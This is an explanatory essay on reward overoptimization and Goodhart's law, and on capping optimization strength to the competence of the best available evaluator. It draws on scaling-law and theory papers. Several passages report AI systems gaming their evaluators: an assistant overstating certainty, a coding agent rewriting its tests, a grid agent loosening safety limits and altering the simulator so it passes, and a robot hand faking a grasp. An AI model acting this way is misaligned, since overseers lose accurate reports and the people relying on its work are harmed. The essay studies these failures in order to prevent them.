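# Limiting optimization strength to the competence of the best available evaluator

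## The argument for a cap when no better evaluator exists

Developers improve AI systems by searching for outputs that score well with a judge, such as a person, a panel or a piece of software. A hard enough search turns up outputs that score well but are bad. The usual remedy is a better judge, but where none exists, developers can instead let the system search only as hard as they can rely on the judge they have. AI safety researchers discuss this as a limit, or cap, on optimization.

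Suppose developers train an AI assistant to write research reports that earn higher scores from a reviewer. The reviewer is careful about structure, clarity and whether the citations exist, but knows little statistics. A statistician would notice when a confident conclusion rests on a misread table. Early in training, the assistant learns to write clearly and cite real papers, and the reviewer and the statistician would agree that the reports have improved. Later, the easiest way left to raise its scores is to sound more certain than the data allow. The reviewer's scores keep rising, but the statistician, if asked, would rate the new reports lower than the old ones.

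The reviewer is an evaluator, meaning anything that scores or ranks a system's outputs. The reviewer's score, which training pushes up, is the proxy score. The statistician is a stronger evaluator, meaning one who detects errors that a weaker evaluator misses and whose verdict people prefer when the two differ. Optimization strength is how selectively the assistant searches for high proxy scores. Formal measures exist, but for now we can simply count the drafts the assistant compares before it submits the highest-scoring one. Overoptimization is the range of optimization strength in which the proxy score still rises while the stronger evaluator's score falls.

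### Goodhart's law as a gap between two evaluators

Goodhart's law describes what happens to the reports. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart proposed that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that go by this name.

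In the regressional variant, the score is the true quality plus random error. The top-scoring reports are good reports that also got lucky, so their quality falls predictably short of their scores. This happens with any inexact measure. In the extremal variant, the search reaches outputs unlike those used to check the measure. For example, a reviewer may have learned from reports with ten to forty citations that well-cited reports are usually thorough, and now meets one with four hundred. In the causal variant, someone changes the score without changing the quality it is meant to measure, like a teacher who raises a class's grades by altering them. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. The standard example, possibly apocryphal, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The mechanisms often occur together, and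 Manheim and Garrabrant stress that their importance depends on how much optimization power someone applies to the proxy, which is why they think AI makes the subject pressing.

All four definitions refer to a goal that the measure should track, but nobody can observe that goal directly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls the true reward an idealization, which researchers replace with independently written tests, expert review or some other imperfect instrument. An experiment that reports a Goodhart failure has therefore compared two evaluators. It makes sense to define the failure as a case where optimizing against a weaker evaluator has made its verdicts diverge from those of a stronger one.

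The statistician makes mistakes too. A second statistician with the raw data and a month to work would find some of them, and a replication of the underlying study might find more. Each better evaluator can find errors the previous one missed, but the hierarchy ends where money, time or human knowledge runs out, and the evaluator at the top still has blind spots. This is the problem of the missing top evaluator. Suppose the developers train the assistant on the statistician's scores, and it learns to write reports that exploit the statistician's blind spots. The training record will show rising scores and a satisfied statistician, just as it would if the reports had really improved.

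Later events sometimes serve as an evaluator, as when a forecast in the report turns out to be right or wrong. But many tasks never get this check, and for others it comes after people have acted on the report.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from the time of GPT-3, shows how experimenters usually deal with this. Because careful human checking is slow and expensive, OpenAI trained a reward model to predict human ratings and used its predictions as the proxy score. The post's mathematics assumes access to the true objective. The post acknowledges that even human preferences can fail to measure what people care about, and sets the issue aside. That is reasonable in an experiment, where the human raters only have to be better than the reward model, but it doesn't help someone who deploys a system when no evaluator is better than the human raters.

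### Whether there is a true standard at all

Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that people have no set of "True Values" inside them that better instruments would reveal, so the top of the hierarchy does not exist even in principle. Humans are physical systems, and to work out what a person wants, an observer has to model the person as an agent with goals. The observer must choose which physical system counts as the person, what to do when the person contradicts an earlier statement, and how to extend a preference to circumstances the person has never met. Different choices yield different values from the same data. For example, two observers can agree on every fact about a reluctant addict's behaviour and still disagree about whether the addict wants heroin.

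The closing post of the series, *Goodhart: Endgame*, contrasts two pictures of Goodhart's law. Under "Absolute Goodhart", we compare the AI's learned values with the True Values. These are a nearly infinitely small target, and strong optimization turns any miss into disaster, so teaching an AI human values looks doomed. Under "Relative Goodhart", we can only compare ways of inferring a person's values with each other. Failure then means pushing the world to a state that is very good under one reasonable interpretation but bad under others, or to a state where describing people as having preferences no longer works.

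The two pictures agree in easy cases. Trainers once rewarded dolphins with fish for each piece of litter they brought out of a pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the litter into smaller pieces. In every sensible model of the trainers, they want a clean pool, so treating that as a fixed fact does no harm. The pictures differ on outcomes about which reasonable models of people disagree, and a powerful optimizer is well placed to find such outcomes.

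A reader of the series objected that Goodhart's law, as an argument about AI risk, never required True Values to exist. The argument works like an impossibility proof, which becomes stronger with each favourable assumption it grants. Even if people had exact and consistent values, optimizing a close copy of them would go wrong, and without that assumption the problem remains or gets worse. Steiner replied that the series was criticizing the naive framing, and that the open question was how to talk formally about a misaligned system without a unique standard to judge it by.

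The objection seems right about the warning, and Neth's philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization* helps with Steiner's question. It studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has many features, the proxy tracks only some of them, and raising any feature uses up limited resources. In the long run, maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. For example, a university department that maximizes its publication count ends up with papers of minimal significance. Whether this counts as a loss depends on what one values, and Neth looks for plausible conditions under which it does. One condition, Actual Balance, holds when some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Stating this condition requires only an ordering of worlds from worse to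 better, which may have gaps and needs no numbers. Two people with rather different values can both accept the condition, and two of Steiner's competing models of the same person can both satisfy it.

So evaluators can be called stronger or weaker without appealing to True Values. People only need grounds for preferring one verdict when two differ. Neth's result describes where maximization ends up but not how fast it gets there. This limitation matters for a cap, because the result supports the belief that a fixed proxy turns harmful at some point but doesn't indicate when.

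### A better standard or a weaker search

One way to respond to a flawed evaluator is to define or buy a better standard. The dolphin trainers could have inspected the whole pool before rewarding the dolphins, and the developers of the report-writing assistant could hire the statistician. *Goodhart: Endgame* remarks that people can often beat Goodhart's law "by hitting it with your wallet". When this option is available, it is usually the right one, because it fixes the errors without sacrificing any of the system's ability. Steiner expects it to work as long as the supervisors understand what the AI is doing, and then to fail dramatically.

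Efforts to improve an evaluator can also stall much earlier. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of work on a language model that judged another system's output, tested on a benchmark of 54 directories. In rounds two through five, the researchers rewrote the content of the grading rubric and made no progress. The only gain came from constraining the order in which the judge produced its output. They suspect the cause is structural, since written instructions are themselves soft targets. The result covers one judge on one benchmark, and other judges may respond better to instruction.

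More generally, a procedure for finding a better standard needs a standard of its own. Abram Demski makes this point in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*. If nobody can write down a perfect objective, the system could instead learn people's values under uncertainty, but the learning procedure would also have an objective that people do not know how to specify perfectly. Demski proposes having the system learn at every level at once and manage the uncertainty throughout, which is still an attempt at a better standard, though a much more ambitious one.

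The other response leaves the evaluator as it is and weakens the search. For example, the assistant hands in the best of four drafts instead of the best of ten thousand, or the developers end its training early. They can also improve the evaluator, which should allow a higher cap. Steiner comes close to this position, recommending that an AI which learns human values be conservative about pushing the world into unfamiliar states. In the comments on the closing post, Steiner added that a trustworthy AI would look at really strange situations and decline to enter them. A commenter answered that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly if people want AI to invent new technologies. Declining helps only when the AI has a familiar option to fall back on.

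### The argument in four premises

The case for a cap combines several claims that people can accept or reject separately:

1. Stronger optimization selects for the evaluator's errors.
2. Errors beyond the competence of the best available evaluator go uncorrected.
3. Below some optimization strength, that evaluator's rankings still improve outcomes.
4. People can know that strength well enough to act on it.

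Competence here means which outputs and tasks an evaluator ranks reliably, and how reliably it ranks them. If the premises hold, developers who have no better evaluator should keep optimization at or below the strength in question. This conclusion depends on each premise. If somebody could still correct the errors, developers could optimize freely and repair the damage afterwards. If even weak optimization made outcomes worse, they should not optimize at all.

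The premise that optimization selects for errors is too strong as worded. Optimization can select for an error, and so do harm, only if the error is larger for some outputs than for others. If the reviewer adds ten points to every report, every score is wrong but the ranking is still perfect. In Wahi's general form, if the proxy score equals the true score plus a constant, choosing the best of any number of candidates cannot systematically lower the true score.

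Uneven errors are still not enough to justify limiting optimization. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong writes the true objective as the proxy plus an unknown difference, and supposes that each possible difference is exactly as likely as its opposite. The differences then cancel in expectation, so an agent that maximizes expected value has no reason to stop short of maximizing the proxy, even if it knows the proxy is imperfect. Armstrong then argues that real proxies lack this symmetry. A nail factory that maximizes its output of straight pieces of metal will end up making few true nails, and nobody has the opposite objective, under which the factory should make even more metal and fewer nails. People therefore also know that maximizing the proxy outright does worse than some default behaviour, and an agent that knows this no longer maximizes the proxy blindly. A commenter doubted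 how much one such fact helps, since the agent may find a different way to game the proxy that the fact does not rule out.

The effect of further optimization depends on how quickly errors grow among extreme outputs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on mathematical work that relates the effect of increasingly extreme selection on a proxy to the tail of the discrepancy, which is the proxy minus the true goal. A heavier tail means that extreme discrepancies are more common. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy, optimization stays useful (benign Goodhart). As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected outputs shrinks towards zero and further optimization becomes useless (weak Goodhart). In strong Goodhart, the correlation turns negative and the expected value of the goal falls,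 in some cases without limit. Maier and colleagues consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy doesn't constrain. The theorems cover specific families of distributions, and applying them to general-purpose AI is a judgment about plausibility that no measurements support.

Optimization does select for evaluator errors in working systems. Wahi reports a production system in which an automated change to a prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved the stated reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, and the system's precision in identifying defects had not changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* goes further, concluding that an optimizer amplifies the defects it starts with and discovers others. In Wahi's case the optimization neither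 improved precision nor reduced it, which is closer to the weak form of the premise than to the strong one. A defensible version of the premise is that stronger optimization selects for whichever errors raise some outputs above others, and that the damage depends on how large those errors become at the top of the ranking.

The premise that errors beyond the evaluator's competence go uncorrected is close to true by definition, provided that "best available evaluator" covers every available check. Evaluators can't be ranked on a single scale of competence. A program that checks file formats can't judge prose, but it catches format errors that a capable language model misses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* therefore requires a change to pass several checks, and a rejection by a mechanical check overrides the model's approval. Mechanical checks are hard to game, but Wahi notes that they are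 narrow, since passing a format check indicates little about whether the content is correct. The premise holds for the errors that remain after every available check, which only a better evaluator could catch.

The rankings often help at low optimization strength. OpenAI tested this with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. When WebGPT generated four answers and returned the one its reward model scored highest, human raters preferred the results by a significant margin. The raters were the stronger evaluator in that test, so the finding is evidence for the reward model's reliability at low strength but doesn't test the raters' own reliability.

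There is no guarantee, however. Wahi gives a small example that one can work out exactly. A system has five possible outputs, which it produces with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true scores are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Evaluator A overrates the two rarest outputs, giving them its highest scores. Evaluator B overrates the most common one, awarding 0.9 to an output that is worth nothing. The system draws some number of candidates and returns the one that its evaluator scores highest. The averages follow from Wahi's numbers:

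| Candidates compared | Score from evaluator A | True score under A | Score from evaluator B | True score under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With evaluator A, a cap of eight candidates more than doubles the true score, while selecting from a hundred leaves it slightly lower than no selection would. With evaluator B, even choosing between two candidates lowers the true score, so the only safe cap is no selection. Neth calls a proxy like evaluator A locally valid. Developers who choose their proxies carefully can hope for local validity, but it depends on the particular evaluator and system, so someone has to check it in each case.

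**Can people know where the gains run out?** This is the most disputed of the four premises. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* gives a numerical example. Someone values x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so they have never noticed that it matters and they maximize x alone. They start at x = 2, where the value is 22, and raise x to 10, where the value is 30. They don't know that x and y draw on a shared pool of 20 units, which is now used up. Each further unit of x takes away a unit of y, and when x reaches 20 the value has fallen to 20, below where it started. If the pool had been used up at the outset, they should not have raised x at all, whereas with an unlimited pool they should have kept going. The commenter argues that knowing Goodhart's law, and even the general shape of the problem, does not tell a person which of these cases they are in. To notice when the value starts to fall,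 they need some access to the true value, or at least a better proxy than the one they are optimizing.

Neth reaches a similar conclusion about "chill optimization", a strategy of optimizing until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. The strategy assumes that people can tell whether things are getting worse. Neth thinks this is hard in general, because the important features may be impossible to measure and the harm may arrive late. Maier and colleagues agree that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, but they draw the opposite practical lesson, that a limit on optimization is therefore necessary. Not knowing the breaking point is a good reason to want a cap, but it also makes choosing one difficult.

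The tension is smaller if a cap only has to be below the breaking point, and Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. Stopping at four candidates would leave a comfortable margin with evaluator A in the table, but with evaluator B two candidates are already too many. In both cases, a developer looking only at the evaluators' own scores would see them rise.

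## How much optimization an evaluator can support

To set a cap, developers need a unit for optimization strength and some idea of how much a given evaluator can support. Counting drafts, as in the previous section, works for best-of-n selection, in which a system produces n outputs independently and returns the one that scores highest. It doesn't work for training, which changes the system itself and leaves no drafts to count. Researchers measure both with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the optimized behaviour has moved from the reference policy, the system's behaviour before optimization.

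### Units for optimization strength

The KL divergence compares an output's probability under the optimized system with its probability under the reference policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the optimized system's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If optimization has changed nothing, the KL divergence is zero.

In an example from OpenAI, a system keeps drawing outputs until one falls in some chosen set. Its KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of the chance that a single draw falls in that set. Restricting a system to the best tenth of its outputs therefore gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, and restricting it to the best one in 22,000 gives 10 nats.

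Best-of-n selection is close to drawing from the top 1/n of outputs, which would cost log n. But the winner sometimes comes from below that line, so the cost is a little lower:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from giving each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n draws has rank u with density n·u^(n − 1). Averaged over the best of n draws, the logarithm of that density is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n.

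*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also proves that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). The win rate is how often the output selected from n samples outscores a single ordinary output.

| Candidates compared | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
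| 8,192 | 8.01 | 99.99% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

Each extra nat of optimization in best-of-n selection takes about 2.7 times as many candidates, so the compute needed is enough to keep the method fairly weak. With sixteen candidates, the winner can outscore a single random output 94% of the time. Selecting from more candidates mostly finds more extreme outputs, which is only worth doing if the evaluator can judge those reliably.

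Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound, and that it comes close to the true value only when the system rarely produces the same output twice. Their counterexample is a system with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many candidates this system compares, it can at most return the better output every time, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.91 nats for a thousand candidates. It works well for long texts, which almost never repeat, but can be badly wrong for a system that answers yes or no.

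The five-output example in the previous section, which also has repeated outputs, shows that nats don't measure danger. The system already produces the output that evaluator B scores highest half the time. Selecting for that output never takes more than 0.69 nats, yet it reduces the true score to zero. With evaluator A, choosing the best of eight candidates uses about 1.1 nats and more than doubles the true score. A cap in nats therefore only makes sense for a particular evaluator paired with a particular system.

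### The rise-and-fall curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) measured how real quality changes as a system optimizes harder against a reward model. Most later work on this subject builds on the resulting curve.

Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements Gao and colleagues needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This was their gold evaluator, meaning a fixed, stronger evaluator that an experiment treats as the truth. They generated 100,000 comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, always labeling the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n selection and by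 reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They recorded the gold score throughout but never used it in the optimization.

As the proxy score went up, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold score of the unoptimized system to zero. Two simple curves fitted the gold score R:

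Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly overoptimization reduces it. By the formulas, the gold score for best-of-n selection peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning curve probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

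Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats. They then used it to successfully predict results for up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies supported more optimization, with β shrinking smoothly as the reward model grew. The size of the system under optimization mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from better responses, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If this holds generally, the right cap depends mainly on the evaluator, and developers need not lower it each time they build a larger system. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately. More capable systems can tamper with the evaluator itself. *Reward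 Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how a coding agent can rewrite the tests that are supposed to check its work. The result about size may not carry over to such agents.

A cap also does not transfer from one optimization method to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. Some changes to a system's behaviour add KL divergence without affecting the gold or proxy score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically go to about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to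 fall, but that figure is not a suitable cap for best-of-n selection.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They favor this explanation because random error in the proxy does not explain the fall by itself. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, outputs with higher proxy scores still have higher gold scores on average. When noise accounts for half of the variance in the proxy score, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of half a point of gold score.

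How much optimization an evaluator can support also depends on the tails of its error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that with light tails, loosening a penalty on KL divergence allows arbitrarily high real utility. With heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy scores while being no more useful than the reference policy.

**How general the curve is.** *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a system directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, and its error was half that of a quadratic fit to the KL divergence. Wang and colleagues report similar patterns in several other settings. However, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a case in which the true score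 falls first and rises later, so the curve need not have a single peak.

Ordinary accuracy tests give limited guidance about where an evaluator will fail. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that reward models with equal validation error withstand optimization equally well. Wang and colleagues describe a later study in which reward models generated text as part of their assessment. Models that reasoned before scoring did better on validation tasks than those that answered directly, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once researchers optimized a system against them. An evaluator can therefore judge ordinary outputs better than another evaluator does and still support less optimization.

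Developers can support more optimization by collecting new ratings as the system changes and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds βd·log k to the final gold score. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay constant across rounds and that distances add up, and it must fail when rounds are very short. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which the benefit shrank with each round. Each round also requires new judgments from the people or model that the reward model imitates. Retraining can bring a reward model closer to its human raters, but it doesn't correct the raters' errors.

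This kind of experiment can't detect those errors. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the mismatch between raters' labels and what people intend. One of their examples is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the gold evaluator shares such a mistake, the curve shows no peak where real quality starts to fall.

### How the limit grows with feedback

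Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies hardly beat chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow a clean pattern. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers a theory of how these results depend on the amount of data.

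Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large collection of possible responses, and each has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. This p stands for the overlap between prompts, and so for how well feedback on one prompt carries over to another. If p = 1, every comparison is useful for every prompt, and if p = 0.01, only one compared response in a hundred is relevant to the prompt at hand. Someone compares M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their scores. The system then uses the comparisons to select a response, staying on average within K nats of a reference policy that ignores quality. Its average gain over the reference policy can be at most

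σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The expression contains a minimum because two separate limits apply. The first comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality shows that moving K nats away from a policy that ignores quality can raise the average score by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). That matches the square-root rise Gao and colleagues found at the start of the curve.

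The second limit comes from the amount of feedback. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. Even a system that knew the exact gold score of every compared response could at most pick the best relevant one. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

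This second limit rises very slowly with the amount of feedback. In the most favourable case, p = 1, 600 comparisons give a logarithm of 7.1 and a ceiling of about 3.8σ. Using 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000, gives a logarithm of 13.3 and raises the ceiling by little more than a third, to about 5.2σ.

Raising the KL budget K above log(1 + 2pM) doesn't raise the ceiling any further, so Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow like log(pM). If K grows more slowly, the system misses possible improvements. In best-of-n selection, the KL divergence grows like log n, so the number of candidates can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Twice as much feedback therefore justifies about twice as many candidates, which adds about 0.7 nats of KL divergence.

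This determines how fast the budget should grow but not how large it should be. Aouad and colleagues show that a system can get within a constant factor of the upper bound by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. Their guarantee for this design stops improving at K = log(p√(2M)). With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, that is 6.7 nats, while the upper bound keeps rising until 13.3 nats. In best-of-n selection, these budgets correspond to about 2,100 and 1.6 million candidates. The budget is also uncertain because it depends on the overlap p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylized measure and do not estimate for real prompts. Lowering p from 1 to 0.01 reduces both budgets by about 4.6 nats.

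The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold evaluator and smaller models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion as proxies. A small language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts covering mathematics, code and other topics, and the gold evaluator compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two. They then applied best-of-n selection to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

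For the proxy with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The peaks clearly grow much more slowly than the data. The square root is harder to confirm, since a line in log M explained 99.0% and the difference was not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, the √(log M) form fit significantly better, explaining 98.9% and 97.2%. An idealized form of reinforcement learning gave nearly the same results as best-of-n selection. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fits explained only 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy.

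The theory assumes normally distributed gold scores, but on all four prompts examined, the distributions were not quite normal and had a longer tail of poor responses. The slow growth therefore does not seem to require exact normality.

These results help less with choosing a cap than the formula suggests. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by consulting the gold evaluator at every value of n they tried, so the fits describe the gain available to someone who already knows where to stop. The fits also describe the height of the peak, while the advice about K is about its location. The search ended at 8.01 nats, so it could not have found a peak at a larger budget.

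### When extra optimization is useless and when it does harm

Aouad and colleagues' theorem does not show the gold score falling under heavy optimization, although they warn that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization. In the proof that the ceiling is nearly attainable, a response's proxy score is its posterior mean, which is its correct average gold score given all the comparisons. The expected gold score of whatever the system selects then equals its expected proxy score, so optimization that raises one also raises the other. Once the information in the feedback is used up, further optimization neither raises nor lowers the expected gold score.

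The gold score declines only if the evaluator misjudges its own errors. Suppose that reports vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and that an evaluator scores familiar reports with a typical error of 0.5 and strange ones with a typical error of 3. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected quality of a familiar report is 0.8 times its score, and that of a strange report is 0.1 times its score. A familiar report that scores 2.5 therefore has an expected quality of 2.0, while a strange one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 0.6. The evaluator will pick the strange report if it goes by raw scores and the familiar one if it corrects for its errors.

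Now suppose that one report in a hundred is strange. The best of ten candidates by raw score will usually be familiar, with an expected quality between 1.3 and 1.4. Ten thousand candidates will include about a hundred strange reports, and the highest-scoring of these will score around 7.9 but have an expected quality of 0.8. The best familiar report will score only about 4.3 but have an expected quality of 3.4. Selecting by raw score from a thousand times as many candidates therefore lowers expected quality, whereas selecting by corrected score would raise it substantially.

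This is a Bayesian correction, and it works for people who know how large the evaluator's errors are on each kind of output. They would normally find this out by comparing its scores with those of a stronger evaluator.

### How much information a safe objective needs

The systems in these experiments choose among texts. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a far more capable system that acts in the world, and prove that under certain conditions almost any fixed objective leads it to catastrophe. The objectives they study are consequentialist, meaning that they score outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about. A designer gives the system a proxy for what the designer wants. The system learns how its environment works, then takes the course of action with the highest expected proxy score.

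Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first is the best expected result of a system that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of a highly competent system maximizing an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. Such a system would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose, and they expect the result to be far worse than the robot on the floor. They place a safety threshold between the two benchmarks and call any performance below it catastrophic.

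One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, and then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent agent could not do this much damage, because it could hardly get a software change accepted. The designer can patch this flaw after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

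Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information, measured in bits, that a proxy must contain about the designer's true objective if the system is to stay above the safety threshold:

bits ≥ D / a

Here a measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has some probability that a capable system will bring it about if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face, and a is the highest of these probabilities. D is a KL divergence between two biased coins. The first lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with a probability slightly above the average result of maximizing an unrelated objective. D is large when safe outcomes are rare, and roughly reflects how much information it takes to specify one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, specifying a safe one takes about ten bits.

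Dividing by a multiplies this requirement because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the environment will allow, so one safe outcome is not enough. If the system's highest-ranked outcome is impossible, it pursues the next one, which must also be safe. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs roughly a million safe entries.

For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. Nobody could supply that much information. But the total depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for the second coin and an attainability of one in a million, the formula requires about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. People could conceivably supply that much information about what they want, but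 a comparison between two outputs conveys at most one bit, so even the 300,000 comparisons in the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues would fall well short.

Reaching terabytes per entry requires safe outcomes to be astronomically rare. This could be literally true, just as almost every random string of letters is gibberish. But a designer can exclude gibberish with one short instruction, because gibberish strings have something in common. The first theorem rules out such shortcuts by assuming that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with equal values within each group and independent values across groups. They argue that the list of alternatives would have to stay about as long. However, the system still cannot learn anything about one group from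 another, and a trained evaluator is useful largely because it can generalize to outputs that nobody has rated.

The theorems also assume that the outcomes a system can reach provide no information about which outcomes are valuable, and that the objective stays fixed while the system learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues see the fixed objective as the most promising assumption to drop. A system that keeps asking the designer questions and updating its objective does not need the designer to supply all the information at the start.

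The first theorem shows that a capable system can end in catastrophe even when its proxy assigns every outcome the correct average value given the designer's information. This seems to contradict the finding that a correct posterior mean makes extra optimization harmless, but the two models assume different starting points. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the reference policy delivers average quality, so a system that follows correct averages has no above-average starting point to lose. Marklund and colleagues start from a default that is much better than a random outcome, which the proxy does not reflect. The proxy may assign the same middling value to a working electricity grid as to some alternative that nobody has considered, and the system will then give up the grid on very slight evidence. An evaluator that accounted for how good the existing state of affairs is would avoid this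 mistake. This argument is close to Stuart Armstrong's point about the nail factory.

### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They replace the full maximizer with a system that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence from the default)

The default is an even mixture of the best policies available to a system that knows nothing. When the optimization strength λ is 0, the system keeps to the default, and as λ grows it approaches full maximization. According to the theorem, for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a positive λ at which the system does better on average than the default. The main condition is that the policies in the default mixture sometimes differ in true value, so that choosing among them can bring a gain.

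The proof constructs a suitable proxy by scaling down the true objective and adding independent random noise to the value of each outcome. Scaling the objective down far enough makes the information in the proxy as small as one likes. As λ rises from zero, the true value initially increases at a rate proportional to the variance of true value among the default policies. That variance is positive, so a small enough positive λ must help.

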